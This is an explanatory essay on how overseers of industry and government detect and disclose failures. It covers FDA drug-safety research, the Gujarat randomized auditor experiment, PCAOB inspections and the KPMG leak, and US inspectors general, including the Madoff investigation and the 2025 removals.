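Kweder also told senators that the share of approved drugs later withdrawn from the market had stayed at 2.7% for decades, which she offered as evidence that the FDA had hardly become careless. She complained that critics saw signs of a cosy relationship with industry whether withdrawals were many or few. The complaint is fair, but it also weakens her evidence, because an agency reluctant to withdraw drugs would leave more unsafe ones on sale and so keep the withdrawal rate down.

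Carpenter, the political scientist who studies agencies' reputations, took a different approach with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), comparing the FDA's approvals with one another. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to fund reviews, and in return the FDA has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. If reviewers rush to meet it, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline should have more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times.

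In the first version of the study, 14% of these drugs were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a black box warning, compared with 3% of other drugs. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not reproduce the figures. An FDA official argued that the vast majority of approvals come at or just before a deadline anyway. In July 2008 Carpenter published a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, that changed the rates to 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

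The gap remained, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could matter a lot. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings and said the FDA had also "missed a whole bunch". He released his raw data and a 151-page memo so others could check his work. If he was right about the FDA's records, the agency lacked a reliable list of its own most serious warnings, which makes it hard to learn from them or give the public an accurate count.

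Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues extended the research in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They argued that a missed deadline is obvious and quickly punished, while the harm from a poor approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. When Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the question in *Time Enough for Safety*, using cleaned data and controls they considered obvious, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had a stake in the result, but Carpenter's team also had a published finding to defend. It remains plausible but unproven that deadline pressure leads to approvals with more safety problems.

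Research summarised by the Cato Institute (2021) found that screening was also laxer before informal deadlines, at the ends of months and years. One remedy it discusses is a "holding tank", in which the FDA would review some drugs from its busiest periods a second time before final approval. This would work much like a back-check, and the FDA could publish the results.

### The 2006 proposals and the 2007 law

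After the Vioxx withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to examine its drug safety system. Graham expected little from the review. He said that a panel in the 1970s had already recommended a separate safety operation with full regulatory powers, and that later internal reviews had assumed the safety staff were the problem.

The institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), was tougher than he had predicted. It found an imbalance between the two offices and proposed giving them joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It also wanted the FDA to:

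- put a safety specialist on each team that reviewed a new drug;
- mark new drugs with a symbol for their first two years on the market;
- formally re-evaluate the evidence on each new drug within five years of approval;
- gain legal powers to require studies and enforce its safety decisions.

The institute did not propose a separate safety agency.

Congress gave the FDA many of these powers in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. About 90% of the studies that companies carried out after approval between 1990 and 2004 were agreed with the FDA rather than required by law, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. From March 2008 the FDA could require a study when a serious risk came to light. It could also order a safety label change after giving the company 30 days to respond and allowing a discussion period of normally no more than 30 days.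 It could require risk management plans too, and *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* counts 284 approved by September 2019.

The law also required the FDA to build a national system for finding drug risks in health records. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* explains that the agency launched this system, the Sentinel Initiative, in 2008. A standing system can answer some questions much faster than a study like Graham's, which had to be set up from scratch.

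Less well-known provisions dealt with candour. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its reviews, including a summary of disagreements within the team and how they were resolved. Managers may not alter a scientific review once it is final. If they take longer than 30 days to clear an employee's article, the employee can submit it for publication with a disclaimer. This rule would have helped Graham, who told senators that managers had still not cleared his Vioxx paper although a journal had accepted it.

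But Congress did not split the authority. The Senate narrowly rejected an amendment by Grassley to strengthen the safety office's role, and the office that approves drugs kept final authority over most of them. The FDA later promised the safety office an equal voice in an internal agreement, which managers can change more easily than a law. Congress also did not require a review of what went wrong when an approved drug proves deadly, though it requires one after a costly bank failure.

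### What the FDA discloses now

In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues examined 560 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019. Of the drugs approved before the 2007 law took effect, 20.7% were withdrawn for safety reasons, received a black box warning or were the subject of an FDA safety communication within five years of approval. For drugs approved afterwards, the figure was 14.4%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among the drugs that faced such action, the median time to the first one fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

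The faster action is encouraging, and new data and powers may well explain part of it. The lower share is ambiguous for the same reason as Kweder's 2.7%. Newer drugs may be safer, or the FDA may be missing more of their dangers, and we can't tell which from a count of the FDA's own actions.

The agency has also made more of its safety data public. Under the 2007 law, it publishes a quarterly list of potential safety signals, which are possible links between a drug and a harm that it has found in reports from patients, doctors and companies. In August 2025 it began updating its public database of those reports daily instead of every three months. Outsiders can now look for a danger almost as soon as reports of it arrive, although a report does not prove that the drug caused the harm.

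In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters refusing to approve drugs that it later approved. That September it published 89 more, for applications it had not approved, and promised to release new ones promptly. Companies had often described these refusals selectively to investors. The letters mostly show problems that the FDA caught, so publishing them does little to embarrass it. The ones about drugs it later approved could embarrass it more, because if such a drug turns out to be dangerous, anyone can check whether the agency had raised the same concern earlier and then dropped it.

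### The cost of too much caution

At the 2004 hearing Senator Don Nickles worried that if Congress gave the FDA "a really hard time", it would become overcautious and take longer to approve drugs, and he pointed out that lives were at stake either way. In Leaver's terms, wrongful approvals are much more exposed than wrongful delays, because a patient harmed by a bad drug can sue and testify, whereas someone who dies before a good drug is approved may never have heard of it. Organised patients and drug companies can partly correct the imbalance by complaining about delay, and the review deadlines grew out of such complaints.

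Excessive warnings can do harm too. In 2003 the FDA put black box warnings on hormone treatments for the menopause after a large trial found cardiovascular and other risks. Psaty contrasted this with the agency's gentler treatment of Vioxx. In November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove most of those warnings, and its leaders said the warnings had scared women away from a useful treatment. This was an unusually direct admission of error, but the officials were criticising a decision their predecessors had made more than 20 years earlier.

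## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, but they can't choose their reviewer or replace one who rejects their drug. A company that needs an audit usually chooses a private firm, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. At companies listed on US stock exchanges, a committee of outside directors chooses the auditor. This makes the auditor somewhat less dependent on the managers whose figures it checks, but the company still pays the bill.

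The arrangement is common well beyond accounting. Credit rating agencies often charge the borrowers they rate, and private auditors check standards for food, timber and carbon savings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. The arrangement costs taxpayers little, and an auditor who returns each year already knows the client's books. An audit firm also has a reason to protect its reputation, because investors and lenders give little weight to an audit by a firm they distrust.

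But a firm can also win business with a reputation for leniency. The conflict of interest is greatest when the auditor has missed something itself. If it finds an error in accounts it approved last year, it must either admit the miss and embarrass its client, or approve the error again.

### Deliberate leniency and unconscious bias

Some auditors sign off on figures they know are wrong, while others sincerely come to believe the figures their client wants. The threat of punishment may deter dishonest auditors, but it has much less effect on those who think their work is honest.

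Max Bazerman, who studies decision-making at Harvard, has argued with colleagues that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested the idea in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Participants read the same information about a company for sale and estimated its value, some as the buyer's auditor and others as the seller's. Their public estimates favoured their own side. So did the private estimates they then gave when rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that they believed their biased estimates. But the participants were only playing a role, and the bias might be weaker in real auditors because of professional training, or stronger because of years of fees from one client.

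Evidence from real markets can reveal bias but rarely shows its cause. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The team closer to the business side may have knowingly biased its ratings or convinced itself they were right.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Farmers there went to court in 1995 over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants would hire and pay private auditors,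 who would visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

Under the rules, an audit firm could lose its certificate for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board reviewed them as little more than a formality. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

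In 2009 the researchers and the board began a two-year trial of a different system. They started with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly placed half of them in a reform group. They then removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, using the same criteria for both groups. That left 233 plants in the reform group and 240 under the old system, most of them textile factories. The reform had four parts:

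- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a fund raised for the study, whatever they reported.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

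Auditors in the reform group knew that back-checks would happen, but not at which plants. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this was possible.

### How often the auditors were wrong

One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit. The back-checks showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which made plants appear compliant but not suspiciously clean.

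The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to make a clean plant look worse, so some probably wrote down a safe number without measuring anything.

| | Old system | Reform group |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

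The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the surplus of readings just under the limit shows that some continued. The 29% is a somewhat uncertain estimate for the whole region. Among plants under the old system, the researchers chose many for back-checks because the plants' auditors also worked in the reform group, and around 30% of all plants submitted no audit in a given year.

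Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm's readings across the two groups. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reform group. This helped to rule out the possibility that the reform had simply attracted more honest firms.

A chemical reading leaves little room for wishful thinking, so most of the false reporting was probably deliberate or the result of skipped work. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about auditors who have to judge what a loan or a brand is worth. Random assignment and central payment might also reduce these auditors' unconscious bias by weakening their ties to the client, but nobody tested that in Gujarat.

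### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reform group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

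Hardly any more plants met the legal limits, because the heaviest polluters made nearly all the reductions in pollution. Honest audits changed behaviour only where a bad reading was likely to lead to a penalty. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

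The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher fees or back-checks. Anyone copying the reform would want to know this, including lawmakers who write payment rules for AI auditors.

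Auditors in the reform group began receiving bonuses for accuracy only in the second year. The pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, while the pollution reported under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect separate from the rest of the reform, although something else could have changed between the two years. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their plants.

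Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. Even with occasional back-checks, an auditor who wanted to keep a client would gain from a reputation for leniency if auditors were not randomly assigned. This reasoning is persuasive because clients complain (or "squawk," in Leaver's term) only about strict auditors, whereas random back-checks can also expose lenient ones.

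The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was so poor that beating it proved little, and that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small engineering works. The blogger doubted that a long and expensive trial was needed to show that such auditors do better. Few people would have predicted the opposite result, but the board had kept the old system despite suspecting for years that the audits were worthless. The back-checks gave the board a measurement instead of a suspicion, and the blogger accepted that the trial had helped to overcome resistance inside the board.

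### How much of the reform survived

The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but also needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015. Since then, plants across Gujarat have paid a set fee for audits, and software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose who audits a plant.

The board did not adopt the on-site back-checks. As of 2019, according to 3ie, its officials were still checking the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. A lack of money or staff, or resistance from auditors, may explain the delay, but no official gave a reason. Without back-checks, the board lacked its best way of finding out how often it was relying on false reports. J-PAL wrote that the board had integrated the tested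 reforms and expanded them across the state, but did not mention that the back-checks were missing.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered the scheme but did not adopt it. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) went further, issuing national rules for environmental auditors in August 2025. Rule 13 requires random assignment. Rule 14 leaves fees to later guidelines, so the rules do not settle whether the plant will pay its auditor directly. They make a central agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance, but do not explicitly require it to repeat their measurements. If an auditor and a government official disagree about a plant, the official's report prevails. That may be sensible when the auditor is careless, but it could also let officials overrule evidence that they missed something themselves.

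Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that the rules also let a company hire auditors to check its own compliance, and do not address the conflict of interest that payment creates. State regulators are poorly placed to recheck the audits, since about half of their approved posts were vacant in 2025.

### The body that audits the auditors

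The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees financial auditors in the United States. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and other large companies whose auditors had approved their accounts. The act still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

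The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review the work behind some of each firm's audits. The most widely quoted result is the share of these audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still have been correct in these cases, but the auditor had not done enough to know.

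By this measure, 26% of the audits the PCAOB inspected at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023 were deficient. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by the former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer. These percentages do not represent all of the firms' audits, because the inspectors choose many audits for their risk. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges back-checked a random sample in the reform group.

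The law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a firm that audits listed companies. Kramer calls this requirement unique among American regulators with inspection powers. But the reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient, and any section on defects in the firm's quality controls, such as its training or its system for reviewing audits, usually stays secret. The PCAOB may publish those defects only if the firm fails to fix them within 12 months.

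The rule gives the firm a strong incentive to fix its weaknesses, and probably makes it more open with inspectors. In the meantime, though, investors rely on the firm's audits without being told of weaknesses the PCAOB has found. If the PCAOB accepts the fixes, investors never learn of the weaknesses and cannot judge whether it was right to accept them, so secrecy meant to help the firm can also hide a mistake by the PCAOB.

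### KPMG and the inspection lists

Inspections like these lose much of their value if the firm knows which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had been doing badly in its inspections when it hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, in 2015. He brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect that year. An employee still at the PCAOB, who wanted a job at KPMG, leaked the plans for the next two years.

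KPMG staff used the information to review audits the firm had already signed and improve the paperwork before the inspectors saw it. A good result would then have shown only that the firm could prepare for an inspection. The PCAOB learned of the leak because someone inside KPMG raised the alarm in early 2017 and the firm told the regulators. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle the SEC's case, which also covered its auditors' cheating on internal training exams.

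### The dilemma of publishing bad news

*Monitor Reputation and Transparency* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2018) examines what a regulator should disclose when it learns that an auditor is poor at its job. Publishing the news warns investors, but it may also destroy the auditor's reputation, and an auditor with no reputation left to protect may stop working hard.

In their model, a good auditor catches every attempt to manipulate a company's accounts. A "strategic" auditor chooses how much costly effort to make, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that effort is also its chance of catching a manipulation. Only the auditor knows which type it is. The company's manager gains from manipulation that goes undetected, and her best level of manipulation is

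m = (1 − x)(1 − â)

where x is the probability she gives to the auditor being good, and â is the effort she expects from a strategic one. Undetected manipulation sometimes leads to a public loss, such as a default. Since a good auditor would have prevented it, the loss reveals that the auditor is strategic.

Suppose the manager expects an effort of 0.4. If she thinks the auditor has a 50% chance of being good, she chooses a manipulation level of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If she puts the chance at 80%, she chooses only 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. An auditor with an excellent reputation therefore has less manipulation to catch, so extra effort prevents fewer losses. An auditor with a very poor reputation can expect low fees whatever it does. When effort is moderately costly, strategic auditors work only when their reputation is between these extremes.

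A regulator that reveals an auditor's type immediately, or after a fixed delay, removes the uncertainty that keeps the auditor working. Marinovic and Szydlowski find that the regulator can do better by disclosing at random times. Under this policy, it publishes bad news about auditors with low reputations, good news about those with high reputations, and nothing about those with the very highest. Publishing good news and hiding bad news is worse than publishing nothing. If the work is so demanding that strategic auditors never do it, disclosure makes no difference on average.

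They count the PCAOB's 12-month rule as a fixed delay and conclude that fixed delays are not the best schemes available. But their model assumes that an auditor's type never changes, so it leaves out repairs, the main reason for the rule. It also assumes a benevolent regulator, while a real one may have inspected a weak firm for years without fixing the problem and may want to withhold the bad news to protect itself. Publishing how many defects inspectors found and how many repairs the regulator accepted, without naming firms, would preserve the reward for making repairs and give outsiders some information about the regulator's own work.

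### The PCAOB in 2026

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then cut the board's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 after a 40-year career at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest accounting firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Logothetis ‘Deeply Honored’ to Be Chosen to Lead PCAOB*). In August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In October it was still setting its agenda for new standards, after its first public comment period on the subject (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*).

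Kramer doubts that the fall in deficient audits from 20% to 8% reflects better auditing alone. If the recent trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5%, and Kramer puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in how inspectors picked the audits. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the improvement a year earlier, but this time it offered no explanation.

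Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation. A firm has 30 days to challenge its draft report, and it can then ask the SEC to review the final version. One law firm told clients that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings. The PCAOB had dated all four firms' previous reports the same day, but it dated these over nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last. The board's new members arrived after 2025 had ended, so they could have softened the final reports but probably not the inspections. The law keeps the challenges confidential, so even if the PCAOB did nothing wrong, it could not easily prove it. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and final reports, since the firms are free to tell them.

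PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis has acknowledged that the board lacks credibility. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board's credibility problem*, he recalled that a representative of one large audit firm had let slip the phrase "manage the PCAOB", and that another said audit committees had stopped paying attention to the board. The PCAOB has also asked the public what inspection information would be most useful, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting*.

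The PCAOB chair's main plan is to change the inspections. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported in April that they would draw on the firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, which could lead the PCAOB to inspect more audits. By June, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he was proposing to put less weight on "a handful of audits in isolation", arguing that a firm's systems determine the quality of its audits. He may be right, but the law keeps defects in those systems secret while a firm fixes them, so the public could learn less from each inspection unless the PCAOB also changes what it publishes.

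## Inspectors general and what limits them

The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, has its own inspector general. An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency from within, and reports to the legislature as well as to the agency's head. Inspectors general uncovered the backdated capital at IndyMac and criticised the FAA's work on the 737 MAX. They make hidden failures more likely to be discovered, because they can read an agency's files without waiting for a leak.

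Congress created an inspector general for the health and education department in 1976, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement there. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to 12 agencies. The Senate committee behind the Act wanted to remove the "inherent conflict of interest" that arises when auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit. By July 2026 there were 70 such offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

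### What the law provides

In half of the 70 offices, including those that cover whole Cabinet departments, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the nominee. In the other half, the agency's own leaders appoint the inspector general. At the SEC, for example, the commissioners choose the person who will investigate their agency. The law requires both kinds of appointment to be based on integrity and ability, without regard to party. A former general counsel of the GAO, Congress's audit office, argued that inspectors general are more independent when the person who appoints them is further removed from the agency. Others reply that presidential appointments bring in politics.

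An inspector general can read the agency's records directly, subpoena documents and hire staff. The agency's head cannot stop an audit or investigation, except in some cases on grounds of national security. But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and the agency may refuse to make them.

Twice a year the inspector general sends the agency's head a report, which the head must pass to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not alter the text. The deadline is seven days for reports of particularly serious problems. Most inspectors general must also post each audit online within three days of giving the agency the final version. An agency head who wants to play down a failure therefore has little room to delay or edit the report.

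Protection against dismissal is much weaker. Most inspectors general have no fixed term. The president can remove presidential appointees, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason. At an agency run by a commission, two-thirds of the commissioners must agree to a removal in writing.

### The SEC and Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, confessed in December 2008 to running the largest known Ponzi scheme. He had paid earlier investors with later investors' money and sent out statements of trades that never happened. Within days, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, announced that staff had received credible and specific allegations about him going back to at least 1999 and had never recommended action to the commissioners. Cox asked the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, to investigate.

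Cox admitted this quickly, but he blamed the staff, and the first warning turned out to have arrived seven years before the date he gave. The SEC was less forthcoming in February 2009, when its officials declined to answer many of a House subcommittee's questions, partly because Kotz's inquiry was under way.

Kotz finished his investigation in less than nine months. The public version of the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) is 477 pages long. Posner reported on the day of its release, in *Inspector General concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled*, that it identifies six detailed and substantive complaints about Madoff. The best known came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who sent the SEC versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version listed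 about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The SEC opened three examinations and two investigations, but none of them uncovered the fraud.

| Inquiry | What prompted it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, 1992 | A firm was offering "100%" safe investments and placing all the money with Madoff | Staff concentrated on the firm and never scrutinised Madoff's own operations |
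| Examination of Madoff, 1992 | The same case | It was brief, and nobody traced the money Madoff used to repay the firm's investors |
| Examination from Washington, 2003–04 | A hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff made the trades he claimed | Staff looked for a different offence, drafted a request for independent trading data and never sent it |
| Examination from New York, 2005 | Examiners found emails in which another firm's employees analysed Madoff's returns | A financial institution replied that it had no record of trading for the period, and nobody followed this up |
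| Investigation from New York, 2006–08 | Markopolos's 2005 complaint | Staff distrusted Markopolos, accepted Madoff's evasive answers and did not check his trades |

The different offence was front-running, using advance knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. The Washington and New York examiners were both looking for it, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. In 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that records who owns American shares. Nobody called the clearing house, although Madoff later told Kotz that he had expected the investigators to do so and expose him within days.

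Kotz found no evidence that examiners or investigators had improper ties to Madoff, or that senior officials had interfered, according to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*. Inexperience and excessive trust explain the failures better than capture does. Madoff also used the failed inquiries to reassure potential investors, telling them that the SEC had already examined him.

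Mary Schapiro, Cox's successor, called the SEC's handling of the case "a failure that we continue to regret". The agency set up specialist enforcement units and a central office for tips, and required surprise checks on many advisers who control their clients' money. In 2011 it disciplined eight employees over Madoff but dismissed none. Its response was candid by the standards of the FAA or the FDA, but Kotz had already documented the failures in detail by the time Schapiro spoke.

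### A scandal in six offices

In April 2010, the same inspector general's office revealed that 33 SEC employees and contractors had regularly viewed pornography on government computers at work. In one month, the agency's internet filter blocked an accountant more than 16,000 times. They made up less than 1% of the workforce, but members of Congress linked the scandal to the SEC's record before the financial crisis.

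Accounting professors James Blann and Roger White used the episode to study how an overseer reacts to exposure, and summarised their results on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The offenders worked at the SEC's headquarters and in six of its 11 regional offices. At first only people inside the government knew which offices these were. The public found out in 2011, after a judge ordered the SEC to name them. Blann and White compared the six implicated offices with the other five in each quarter from 2008 to 2013. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all the offices equally, such as the aftermath of Madoff.

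In the quarter when the scandal broke, the implicated offices opened about 145% more investigations of public companies, or five instead of two for a typical office. They did so again in the quarter when the public learned their names. Both surges were largely over within a quarter. Headquarters also opened more than twice as many investigations of companies in those offices' regions, although the second of these increases was not statistically significant.

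Investigations were confidential at the time, so the offices could not have been trying to impress the public. Blann and White conclude that the offices were responding to their own leaders and Congress, who could see the case numbers. Because the surges were short, Blann and White checked whether they were only for show by looking at a type of enforcement notice that the SEC issues only in serious cases. The number of these notices rose too. Serious cases usually take years, so the offices had probably sped up work they had already begun.

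The study shows that exposure can change what an overseer does within weeks, but not that the SEC became better at its job. An office that suddenly opens five investigations instead of two may have been neglecting good cases, or it may have started opening weak ones. Comparing how often investigations from the surge and from ordinary quarters led to charges would help distinguish these explanations. With only 11 offices, one or two unusual regions could also affect the result. Staffing at the implicated offices fell by about 5.5% after the public learned their names, which could have weakened their later work.

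The scandal also involved personal misconduct rather than a missed problem. The offices responded with more cases, but the study did not measure whether they became more open about their mistakes. An inspector general who publishes a missed problem might prompt a similar burst of activity without lasting improvement in how the agency handles warnings.

### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, in his first week back in office, President Trump removed 18 inspectors general by the Congressional Research Service's count, or 17 by CBS News's. They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress received neither the 30 days' notice nor the reasons that the law requires.

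Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious." But she refused to reinstate them, because Trump could have given the proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. Government Executive (2025) reported that she did not consider the missed notice serious enough to justify an injunction. The law therefore gives inspectors general almost no job security, though it does give Congress a month to object to a removal.

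Reyes put off deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). In July Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, so the former inspectors general were still waiting for a decision on their pay.

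The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear how the ruling affects Congress's power over the appointment and removal of inspectors general. *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (Garvey, 2021) had concluded that Congress could probably protect most of them from removal without cause, but warned that the court's position was still changing. The ruling may also weaken the two-thirds rule at commissions, because a president who can replace commissioners can seek ones who will vote to remove an inspector general.

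The White House defended the removals by calling the former officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", and Trump said some people thought some of them were unfair or not doing their job. Presidents do need a way to remove a bad inspector general, and having to prove cause could protect a lazy one. The 1978 Act already avoids this problem by requiring only a reason and some notice. Trump gave no reasons for individual removals, so Congress could not judge whether any was justified.

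### Inspectors general who work closely with the agency

The choice of replacements may matter as much as the removals. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, Trump appointed Cheryl Mason, a former senior adviser to the department's secretary. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that she stopped issuing public early alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's office complained that they distracted its staff. Drafts that NOTUS obtained show she also cut whole sections of a report on how the loss of primary care doctors had affected the health system.

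Mason told staff that those sections were outside the report's scope. She confirmed to NOTUS that she had ended the alerts, which she considered burdensome and not very useful. She also said that she alone makes the final decisions and that her office remains independent. Much of the article relies on unnamed employees, but the drafts and Mason's confirmation support some of its most serious points.

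The acting inspector general at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, Brian Harrison, told staff that Congress had meant inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary". An inspector general who gets on well with the agency may persuade it to accept more recommendations. But the Act's safeguards mainly stop the agency's head from altering a report, so they do little when the inspector general removes awkward pages before the report is final.

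### Budgets, vacancies and missing records

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut funding for inspectors general in Cabinet departments by an average of 12% from 2024 levels, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*. Congress has so far resisted cuts overall, but by May 2026 the average Cabinet department's office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

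The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026), by Jaron León and Chris Piper, found that the offices issued an average of 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in 2020–24. The three offices that had lost the most staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the largest drops in investigative reports, between 54% and 59%. The counts do not measure quality, and the Partnership has criticised the administration's workforce cuts. Still, one would expect offices that lose staff to produce fewer investigative reports, because the law leaves most investigations to their discretion.

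The Treasury's Office of Inspector General has lost 31% of its staff. Federal law would still require it to review a costly bank failure, but it would have fewer people to do what it did after IndyMac failed, when it searched for similar cases at other banks.

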